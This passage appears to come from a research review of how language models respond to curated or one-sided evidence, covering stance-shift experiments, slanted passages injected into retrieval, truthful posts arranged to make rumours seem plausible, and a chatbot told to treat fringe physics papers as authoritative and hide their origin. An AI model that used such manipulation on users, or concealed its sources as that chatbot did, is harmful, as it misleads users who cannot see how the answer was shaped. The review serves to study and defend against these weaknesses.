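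In the first experiment, the new information contradicted what the model had learned in training, whereas in DERELAB it contradicted what the model had read and concluded earlier in the same conversation. Reliance on training therefore can't explain why models in DERELAB kept to their earlier conclusions. Having already answered may be part of the reason, since it lowered the rate at which Claude and GPT-5.5 followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences by about 14 percentage points, but that is far too little to account for GPT-5.1's 3.5%. Shapira and colleagues also challenged models after they had answered, and credible sources still had more influence than the user.

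The studies also differ in whether models could reason before answering. The prompts in the sycophancy study asked for only the option letter, so models could not write out their reasoning. Only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, appeared in both studies. A direct test would use one model and one set of facts, and vary whether the new message names the answer, whether the model has already committed to an answer, and whether it can reason first.

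Until someone runs that test, the most likely reading is that models readily accept a stated conclusion but are hard to move with a fact whose consequences they have to work out. This would be a problem for the user with five favourable studies. Each paper states that the treatment works, while the fact that the user picked them from twenty only weakens the case, much like an update in DERELAB, without indicating what the right answer is. A model might then accept the conclusion and fail to discount it. It might even tell the user that the selection weakens the evidence, as GPT-5-mini did with its weakened conclusions, and still answer as confidently as before.

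### Deference and a curated set

Models that defer heavily to documents may be misled by a curated set. A model that accepts a single unsourced sentence 98% of the time will probably accept five genuine studies, especially about a treatment it knows little about. But we can't tell from this rate whether the model would allow for how the user chose the studies. None of these experiments varied how the documents were selected while keeping their text the same. The test of stated accuracy comes closest, since it kept the claim fixed and changed the description of the source, but an accurate source can still be selective.

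Making models defer less to documents would not solve the problem either. Suppose a developer halves the effect of every document on the model's log-odds, which is roughly what pruning did to reliable corrections in Llama. Five favourable studies drawn at random should multiply the odds that the treatment works by 69, but the model would multiply them by the square root of 69, about 8.3, and give a probability of 89% instead of 98.6%. If the user had picked the five from twenty, the text would be the same and the model would again give 89%, when the right figure is 57%. To reach 57%, the developer would have to cut the effect of documents by about 94%, and the model would then give 57% for the random draw as well.

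## What happens when every document favours one side

A model that repeats a single false sentence may still be more careful with a set of sources on a disputed question, because its training data probably included both sides. Researchers have tested this by giving models sets of documents that all, or nearly all, support the same side. Most models' answers shifted towards that side, often by a lot, though on some questions they didn't shift at all.

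### How far models move

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 contested issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that presents both sides of debates on subjects from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They asked models to choose a side when the prompt contained no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. Because wording can sway a model, they wrote six neutral versions of each question, half of which listed the two positions in reverse order, and ran each version 15 times.

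Triedman and Shmatikov tested five models on every issue: Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To save money, they ran GPT-4o, Grok 3 and the smaller versions of both on only ten of the issues that most divided the first five models.

All nine models shifted their answers on many issues, roughly in proportion to each side's share of the arguments. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. With only arguments for removal, it chose removal every time, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. When one of the four arguments dissented, those rates fell to 93.3% and 59.4%.

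Triedman and Shmatikov summarise how much each model changes its position with an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. Scores on the full set of issues ran from 5.2 to 7.1. The scale makes these scores look misleadingly small, because a model could reach 100 only by abandoning its original position even when every argument supported it. A model that starts out certain, switches whenever most of the arguments oppose it and otherwise keeps its position would score only 33. The score also gives a switch after a balanced set of arguments three times the weight of a switch after a one-sided set, so it is a poor measure of how models respond to one-sided evidence.

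The arguments on ProCon are detailed and cite their sources, but much thinner material also works. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 30 polemical questions about history, politics and religion, with between three and seven arguments for one side of each. Every argument was a single plain sentence. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the majority decided its position. The table shows the share of the 30 questions on which the model took the arguments' side, when the arguments appeared as a simple list:

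| Model | Yes/no question, no arguments | Yes/no question, with arguments | Agree/disagree question, no arguments | Agree/disagree question, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 60% | 3% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% | 3% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 10% | 3% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 43% | 0% | 10% |

The size of the shift depended heavily on the wording of the answer options. The same arguments changed Mistral's answer to the side they supported on three questions when the options were "yes" and "no", and on 16 when they were "I agree" and "I disagree". With only 30 questions, each one accounts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

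As a control, Cisneros-Velarde swapped each question's arguments for those belonging to a different question. Llama 3.3 70B had said "yes" to 43% of the yes/no questions with the right arguments, but it said "yes" to only 7% with the wrong ones, slightly below its starting point. Extra text alone therefore did not cause the shift. Cisneros-Velarde also takes this as evidence against sycophancy, but the control doesn't separate sycophancy from a response to the evidence well. A list of reasons for opposing a policy is both evidence about the policy and a strong hint about what the user thinks of it, and swapping in unrelated arguments removes both.

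Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used real web pages. GPT-4o wrote yes/no questions on which people disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for each possible answer and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. The resulting dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question and split almost evenly between the two sides. The table shows how often four models changed their initial answer after reading the documents. The last two columns come from a sample of 200 questions:

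| Model | All documents, both sides | Only documents against its answer | Rewordings of one document against its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When every document opposed its answer, each model abandoned that answer about two times in three. When an answer changed, it took only 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents on average. Naphade used models to grade the documents on the citations, data or expert testimony they contained, and three-quarters were rated weak, the lowest of three grades.

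Rewordings of a single document changed even more answers than separate documents did, although they added no information. Clarity and length may explain part of that gap. A language model wrote the rewordings, which may have made them clearer than ordinary web text. The reworded sets may also often have been longer, because the average question had fewer than five distinct documents on each side.

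Naphade also found that asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their probabilities. However, the request came after the models had answered, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

### One document on the other side

A single dissenting document can undo much of the effect. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When one argument for the law was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment, a single argument moved answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points.

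The number of arguments on each side could not justify a swing of that size. With the numbers used for the treatment, adding one unfavourable study to three favourable ones lowers the probability that it works from 93% to 84%. Llama may have already favoured the law, so one supporting argument could have been enough to return it to that position. The forced choice also exaggerates the change, because a model close to the midpoint can reverse all its answers after a small shift in its leaning.

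GroupQA shows a milder version of the same effect. When Naphade gave the models one document on each side and then added more to one side, the models changed their answers less often and needed more documents before they did. Document order also mattered slightly. With equal evidence on both sides, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

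Users can't rely on a model to tell them which document decided its answer. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions.

If a user uploads five papers on one side, a search tool could add a paper from the other as a precaution. These results suggest that even one good paper may have a large effect on the answer. This sensitivity is a weakness when the literature really does point one way, because one poor dissenting paper could outweigh several good ones.

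### When models did not move

Each of the five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on the full set of issues kept its position on some of them after reading one-sided arguments. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model already chose the same side at least 95% of the time before it had read anything. On 21 issues, including school vaccine mandates and book bans, all five models were this consistent and agreed with each other.

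Some answers moved away from the arguments. After reading only arguments against a ban on TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the ban 12.2 percentage points more than before. Such reversals were usually small. Claude Opus 4 had the most, on 26 issues, but they averaged only three points, and Triedman and Shmatikov attribute their frequency to the model's tendency to refuse to take sides. On gun control, it declined 83.3% of the time when given no arguments. With any set of arguments, even a balanced one, it almost never refused, and answers on both sides replaced the refusals. For users, the loss of refusals may matter more than the reversals, since a few documents are enough to get an opinion the model would otherwise have withheld.

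In Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, most answers stayed negative or neutral despite the arguments. When the prompt stated the arguments' position and asked the model to confirm it with "yes" or "no", almost every response was neutral, with or without arguments. The results showed no consistent sign that seven arguments worked better than three, but the number of arguments varied by question, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of quantity.

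Larger models may change their answers less in response to documents. Naphade measured how much the full, mixed set of documents changed the probability of "yes" in ten versions of Llama and Qwen. A curve fitted to the results gives an average change of 18 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 12 for one with 70 billion. Size accounted for less than half of the variation. The prompt also told models to use only the information provided, so models that changed less were following the instruction less closely. Naphade reports elsewhere that DeepSeek-R1-8B changed ten times as much as Llama-3.1-70B, but the figures behind that comparison almost match the change in each model's average answer, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

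The best evidence of stability comes from an automatic fact-checking system that Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, ran with Llama 3.1 8B. The system checks a claim in stages:

1. The model writes imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim.
2. Software searches a stored collection for text that resembles those articles.
3. The model turns what the search returns into questions and answers, and judges the claim from them.

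Bakke and Heggelund changed only the first stage. They tested three versions, telling the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and ran every version on the same 500 claims. About half of the retrieved documents differed between versions. Yet the supporting version raised the share of claims judged "supported" by only 4 percentage points, or 20 claims, compared with the original system. In the other two versions, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

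This is a counterexample to the idea that slanting a search always slants the answer. It is weaker evidence about one-sided sets of documents, because Bakke and Heggelund slanted the search text and not the documents. Every version searched the same collection, and a search for support for a false claim can easily return pages that refute it. Of the documents that the supporting or refuting search found, 42% turned up in both, and these may have included the decisive ones.

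Changes in individual verdicts could also cancel out in the totals, if some claims moved from "refuted" to "supported" and others moved the opposite way. One claim that Bakke and Heggelund traced in detail received three different verdicts across the original system and its three variants.

### Accurate passages that mislead

People other than the user can also make a set of documents one-sided. If search software draws on the open web, someone can add accurate passages that all favour one view, and these may push other passages out of the results. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, measured how this affects models' answers to open questions, such as whether governments should tighten limits on carbon emissions.

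Wu and Saxena first scored how far each passage leans, using software called an encoder. The encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, which places passages with similar meanings close together. They took several passages with different stances on the same question and found the direction in which the passages differed most. A passage's score is its position along that direction. For 350 passages on 50 questions, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's judgement of how strongly each passage supported or opposed a position.

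On 452 topics, the models' answers took on the slant of the retrieved passages, even though the prompt included instructions to think critically about them. The effect was similar in size for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. It grew with the number of slanted passages and was smaller on questions that left little room for different views.

An automatic fact-checker accepted 73% to 79% of the sentences it could check in the slanted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones, so filtering for accuracy would have favoured the slanted material. The checker rejected some sentences in both groups, so the passages were only roughly accurate, though the checker also makes mistakes.

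Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, filters passages before the model reads them. An added passage must be highly relevant to be retrieved and strongly slanted to have an effect, so BiasDef ranks the candidate passages by relevance and finds the cut-off at which the slant of those above differs most from the slant of those below. It then discards the passages above the cut-off and gives the model the most relevant of the rest.

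The filter reduced the slant in answers by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6, depending on the model, and by factors of 2.5 and 4.9 on two other collections of questions. It also removed some relevant documents. Even when nobody had added any passages, the share of relevant documents that reached the model fell from 64% to 56%. The filter also needs passages with different slants to choose from, which it doesn't have if a user uploads five studies that all favour a treatment.

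A set of documents can also mislead by suggesting a conclusion that none of them states. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events. For each rumour, a model read a series of truthful social media posts chosen to make the rumour seem plausible, then judged whether the posts supported it. In one case, posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages at the windows and a count of 13 people. The model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post had said so.

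Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and none was newer than 2025. Further review removed few of the errors. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote among five runs of the same model, the acceptance rate was still between 59.6% and 75.0%. When a separate model saw the posts and the reports from all five runs, the rate was 57.7% to 69.5%. All the reports were based on the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

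Hu and colleagues propose a check called Grounded Monitor. A model labels each post according to whether it would establish the claim if accurate, only makes the claim plausible, counts against it or is irrelevant. If the posts as a whole strongly favour the claim but no single post establishes it, the monitor warns the model judging the claim, which can then answer "uncertain". With the warning and this extra option, the share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. When Hu and colleagues replaced the real people and places with invented ones and generated new posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

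Some of that gain may come from caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour. A model that never accepted any claim would therefore have scored 66%, while the four models scored between 68% and 77% in the version with invented names. The monitor also has trouble with true claims that depend on several posts. In 61% of the sets built around true claims, it found no single post that established the claim.

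The monitor would not flag the problem with the five favourable studies, because it checks for support and each study directly supports the claim that the treatment works. In the Sydney posts, by contrast, a careful reader can find a gap between a count of people and a count of hostages.

### Ten fringe papers in a custom chatbot

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up two custom chatbots on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative views in science. One chatbot's papers were about gravitational waves, and the other's were about the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic and quantum physics that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from theory. At first glance, the experiment resembles a user uploading ten documents and asking what they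 show.

Two physicists marked the chatbots' answers out of ten for correctness, along with answers from ordinary ChatGPT. Their marks for five of the 11 questions were:

| Question | Ordinary ChatGPT | Custom chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can a closed mathematical expression represent it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
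| What are gravitational waves? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Has the LIGO observatory detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

Across all six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the custom chatbot 1.4. An answer could get a low mark even if its "yes" or "no" was right. For example, the chatbot said that gravitational waves exist but denied that they are ripples in spacetime. Its answers were fluent, and Collins and colleagues report that the non-physicists among them could not have spotted the errors without help.

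The chatbot also worded its answer about the fine-structure constant misleadingly. It described what authors had found "across the literature", which a reader would naturally take to mean physics as a whole, but the answer covered only ten papers from one archive.

However, Collins and colleagues had told the chatbots to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. The experiment therefore shows that a model will follow these instructions, but not what it does by default when a user uploads ten papers. Testing the default would require supplying the same papers without those instructions. Ordinary ChatGPT's good marks suggest that the underlying model had the knowledge to object.

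The experiment still matters to people who use a chatbot that someone else configured. They can't see the instructions or which papers were chosen, so they can't correct for either. The size of the gap in marks is less informative, because the physicists who chose the papers also wrote the questions. Some of the questions, such as whether the constant is related to the golden ratio, were directly about claims in the fringe papers.

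### What a stance shift proves

These experiments show that one-sided documents often change models' answers a lot. They don't show that the models mistook a selected set for a representative sample, since a careful reader with good reason to trust the set would also change their answer a lot. The models weren't told how the documents were chosen, so we can't say how much their answers should have changed.

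Forcing a choice makes the results even harder to interpret, because 98.6% for a random draw and 57% for a pick from twenty both become "yes". A reader who ignored the selection and one who allowed for it perfectly would therefore both shift from an even split to 100% agreement. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" also cannot warn the user that the documents are one-sided.

The issues in Triedman and Shmatikov's test provide somewhat better evidence of a mistake, because they are well-known controversies for which ProCon lists almost equal numbers of arguments on each side. Five arguments drawn at random from an evenly divided debate would all fall on the same side only about one time in 16. A model familiar with the debate should therefore treat five arguments on one side as a sign that someone may have selected them. Most of these arguments were probably also in its training data, so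 reading them again should change its view very little.

The models' responses can be defended in two ways. First, a reader can judge an argument on its merits, unlike a study result, and a sound argument remains sound whoever picked it. Second, the questions are matters of opinion with no correct answer to compare against, and a model might reasonably interpret the prompt as a question about which side the supplied text supports better.

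Hu and colleagues tried to use a finer measure of influence to distinguish misleading sets of posts from sets that really established their claims. They recorded how strongly each post, read alone, changed a model's belief in a claim, and calculated how much this varied within a set. The variation was similar in both kinds of set. A threshold based on sets of short, unconnected fragments would have flagged between 81% and 100% of the well-supported sets, depending on the model.

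A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model reasoned well about selection. Cao and Sun mention a theoretical model of a trial in which the jury treats the evidence as a random sample, although the parties selected it. When both parties produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. Similarly, a language model might do well on balanced sets of documents but fail to allow for selection when every document favours one side.

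A better test would compare a model's answers when the prompt describes the same documents as a random draw and as a biased pick. But a model might simply become more cautious whenever a prompt mentions choosing, so the experiment also needs descriptions that mention a choice but should make no difference. Using an invented treatment would keep the model's memory out of it. With the same five favourable studies and even odds at the start, the right answers would be:

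| What the prompt says about the five studies | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Someone drew them at random from the literature | 98.6% |
| They are the five most recent of twenty | 98.6% |
| Someone picked five favourable studies from ten | 86% |
| Someone picked five favourable studies from twenty | 57% |
| Someone picked five favourable studies from fifty | 50% |

The second row assumes that a study's date has nothing to do with its result. If a model's confidence drops as much there as in the fourth row, it is reacting to the mention of a choice, not to what the choice implies. The percentages are right only if the prompt also gives the 0.7 and 0.3 chances of a favourable result.

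The experimenter should ask for a probability and compare the model's discount with the correct one. In log-odds, the random draw is worth 4.24 and the pick from twenty 0.27, so the correct discount is 3.97:

share of the correct discount = (log-odds for the random draw − log-odds for the pick) ÷ 3.97

If a model answers 95% for the random draw and 85% for the pick from twenty, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73. That drop of 1.21 is about 30% of the correct discount. A yes/no test would not show this discount, because the model would answer "yes" both times.

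## Whether models notice that evidence is missing

We found no published experiment that measures how often models warn users, unprompted, that a set of papers is one-sided, though one may exist. An experimenter could give models such sets, ask an ordinary question and count the warnings. Researchers have measured related abilities, such as spotting a deleted line or doubting a poor source, but we can't infer from those results how often a model would warn the user.

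In the closest experiment we found, Usman (2026) gave seven openly available models sets of 45 short posts, 35 favouring either office or remote work and ten neutral (*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*). The models then made six workplace decisions, such as whether to expand the head office, each with an office-centred, a hybrid and a remote-centred option. With the options numbered 0, 1 and 2, the choices after pro-office and pro-remote posts differed by about 0.6 on average.

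In one version, the prompt warned that an untrusted ranking system had selected the posts and might have overrepresented one viewpoint. These models still barely discounted the posts. The warning reduced the gap by only 0.025 on average, which could easily be chance. But the models could answer only A, B or C, so they had no way to warn anyone.

Usman also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found no statistically clear effect from the 45-post sets. Smaller sets had more influence. Averaged over the six decisions, five one-sided posts produced a gap of 0.33 in the choices of one version, Sol, compared with 0.08 for 45 posts. The larger sets may have made the slant obvious, but the ten neutral posts could also explain the difference. Free-text answers might have shown which explanation was right.

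### Why a gap is hard to see

Nothing in a text marks where something is missing, so to notice a gap, a reader has to know what the complete version would contain. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested the easiest case, in which the model is given the complete version along with the shortened one. They took poems, number sequences and code changes, deleted about a tenth of the lines, and asked models to list the missing lines. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others.

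The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking, averaged 71.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3, and no model scored above 40 on code changes. Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead, the three models they tried scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

Fu and colleagues think models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the next word, since a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader.

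Current models may do much better, but we found no results for them. In June 2026 the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only 14 models and the same top scores. A model that can run code could also write a short program to compare two versions line by line. That wouldn't help with five uploaded papers, because the user hasn't supplied the full literature to compare them with.

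Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts a medical note, and a second model, called a judge, checks the note against the transcript. They tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed, where random guessing would give 50%.

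Rewording the prompt or taking votes among several judges made the judges complain more or less often, but no better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Fox and colleagues had more success when they split the task in two:

1. List the facts that the transcript establishes.
2. Check whether the note contains each one.

This method replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about what is present. A version with a separate check for each fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in one prompt caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both are improvements, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions.

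To apply this method to the five favourable studies, a model would have to list what a full literature on the treatment should contain. It could recall trials from training, which works only for treatments it knows well, or search a trial registry if it has a search tool. If it can do neither, it could still reason that five randomly chosen studies are unlikely to all be favourable, which suggests that something may be missing but not what.

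An incomplete list can be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether the internet technical standards cited in an answer were still in force. Given an accurate record of which standards had replaced which, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted some entries from the record and looked at the 24 outdated citations that those entries would have exposed:

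| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models apparently took a missing entry to mean that nothing had replaced the standard, even though the texts they were given suggested otherwise. This is troubling because the models are fairly recent and still treated an incomplete collection as complete. But a model might be more careful with five uploaded papers, since people don't expect those to be complete as they would an official record.

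### Poor sources and retracted papers

A model might also warn the user because it doubts a source. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models act on such doubts. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. In one task, the only document that answered the question was an unreliable one, such as a short story in which a character remembers an agency's budget. They instructed models in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources and to decline if they weren't confident. Every model still failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable answer nearly every time.

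Models did much better when a reliable document gave a different answer. They could also identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly. So they could judge reliability, but often used that ability only when they had a better source to compare with. A one-sided set allows no such comparison, because its documents all agree. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering did better, so current models may be less easily misled.

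Retracted papers pose a different problem because they can still look sound. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of its topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not complete all five correctly for any paper.

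The first two questions come closest to testing unprompted warnings, since they don't mention retraction. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for eight. A low count doesn't necessarily show caution, because the tool may not have found the paper. Retraction is also easier to check than selection, because public databases list retracted papers, while no database records why a user chose five particular studies.

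### Reaching the same conclusion as experts

Cochrane is an organisation whose volunteer experts search for the studies of a treatment and assess them together in a systematic review. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 of these reviews. They asked 284 questions about how an outcome compared between two treatments, and the models could answer that it was higher, lower or the same, that there was insufficient data, or that the effect was uncertain.

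DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Three clinicians averaged 72% on samples of 20 questions, with the same material and about ten minutes per question. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". For example, the reviewers had judged a trial of COVID testing in schools inconclusive, partly because about a quarter of the control schools had no data on staff tests. None of the models got this right, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing data.

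Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism, and a prompt telling them to consider each study's design and strength of evidence did not fix this. The paper's evidence includes DeepSeek V3's accuracy, which was 92.5% when every study by itself supported the reviewers' answer but 41.2% when none did. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek V3 also decided which answer each study supported. A model that finds the right answer in each study separately will tend to find it in all of them together. When no single study gives the right answer, a model may have to pool the results statistically, which takes more than scepticism. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

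The benchmark doesn't test whether models notice missing studies, because Cochrane's experts had already searched for the relevant studies. An experimenter could adapt it to test this by withholding the unfavourable studies from some questions.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and asked them for probabilities instead of verdicts. Each question contained a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell, and up to 16 related experimental results. The model had to state the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. Direct tests supported half of the hypotheses.

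Igoe and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than 0.25. Yet both models gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. Their probabilities were too low overall, and models also tended to react too strongly to individual results.

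Current models can therefore recognise stronger evidence but still adjust their confidence by the wrong amount. An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), found that seeing only part of the relevant evidence slightly raised models' confidence, in most cases much as seeing all of it did. If a model lowers its probability from 97% to 80% after being told that someone picked the studies, the direction is right, but the 80% may reflect poor calibration as well as a failure to allow for selection.

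A confident answer also doesn't prove that the model overlooked a problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four models 150 claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". The models still chose a side on 21% to 48% of the claims. When asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two of the models said it was for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had chosen a side. The models could see both sides of the evidence, so they didn't have to infer that anything was missing. A test of whether models flag missing evidence should still ask what they noticed as well as record what they volunteered.

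### A direct test of flagging

An experimenter could measure flagging directly as follows:

1. Choose 100 treatments that the model knows and invent 100 that it can't know. For the known ones, use published studies from literatures that a systematic review has covered. For the invented ones, write study reports of similar length and quality.
2. Prepare a balanced set of five studies for each treatment, with favourable and unfavourable results in roughly the same proportion as in the full literature. Also prepare a one-sided set of five favourable studies.
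3. Present the one-sided set in three ways: with no account of its origin, with a statement that the user picked five favourable studies from twenty, and with a statement that someone drew the five at random.
4. Ask "Does this treatment work?" and let the model answer freely, with no hint that the test concerns bias.
5. In separate copies of the conversation, ask for a probability, and ask whether any relevant evidence might be missing. Also ask for a probability with no documents, to measure the stance shift.

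The separate copies matter because either follow-up question might prompt a caution that the model would not have volunteered.

A flag should count only if it concerns the set of documents. "There may be other studies that found no benefit" counts, but "more research is needed" doesn't, because a model could say that about almost anything. When the user has admitted to picking the studies, the model should say that this weakens the case, not just repeat the admission. A language model could do most of this scoring, since models are good at finding things that are present in a text, as a flag is. People who don't know which set of documents the model saw should check a sample of the scores.

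The false-flag rate is the share of balanced sets on which the model gives the same warning. It matters because users may stop reading warnings that appear every time, and because a model can catch more omissions just by warning more often. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that reasoning models caught more news previews that mislead by leaving out context, but also raised more false alarms. With 100 treatments in a group, a flag rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test could detect only fairly large differences between models.

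The results in the next table are invented. They show how a model can flag missing evidence without discounting for it, or vice versa, on treatments it doesn't know. The example uses the same chances of a favourable study as before and starts from even odds. The right probabilities are 98.6% for the random draw and 57% for the studies picked from twenty. When the prompt doesn't mention the studies' origin, the right answer depends on how often users pick their studies.

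| Invented model | Flags on one-sided sets, origin not stated | Flags on balanced sets | Probability, random draw | Probability, origin not stated | Probability, picked from twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| B | 4% | 3% | 97% | 75% | 59% |
| C | 92% | 89% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| D | 5% | 4% | 60% | 60% | 59% |

Model A would score highest on a test that counted only warnings about missing evidence. It warns about the right sets of studies, but its stated confidence that the treatment works stays near certainty, even after the user admits to picking the studies. A user who trusts that confidence more than the warning would be badly misled.

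Model B discounts well for missing evidence, but its answers hardly ever mention the discount. The user gets a sensible estimate of 75%, with no suggestion that a search for other studies might change it.

Model C flags slightly more one-sided sets than Model A does, but its flags are almost useless because it also flags nearly all the balanced sets. If half of all sets are one-sided, a set that Model A flags has a 92% chance of being one-sided, compared with only 51% for a set that Model C flags.

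Model D gives nearly the right answer for the picked studies, but only because it ignores most of the evidence, as its answer for the randomly drawn studies shows.

Comparing known and invented treatments would help show why a model flags missing evidence. If a user uploads the two published trials of vilazodone, a model that recalls the FDA's records might point out that five negative trials are missing. That would be more useful than a general warning, but it would show only that the model recalled the trials. With an invented treatment, the model would have to infer from the documents alone that other studies may exist. If it flagged 80% of one-sided sets on known treatments but only 10% on invented ones, it would probably fail to warn users about obscure treatments, where they depend most on the documents they supply.

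The experimenter should also run the test without a search tool first, because a model that routinely searches could find the other fifteen studies without having suspected that they were missing.

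## Whether models use information about where evidence came from

A user who uploads five favourable studies might add "I picked these from twenty" or "Three of these use the same patients". Either remark should lower a reader's confidence, even though the studies themselves stay the same. Researchers have mostly tested whether models use the second kind of remark, about shared origins. These tests are a good substitute for a test of selection because the best of them keep the evidence the same and change only where it came from.

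### What a second report from the same source is worth

Suppose two papers both find that the treatment works, and the chance of a favourable result is, as before, 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the papers report separate trials, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, which raises the probability that the treatment works from 50% to 84%. If the second paper copies the first, the ratio stays at 2.3 and the probability at 70%.

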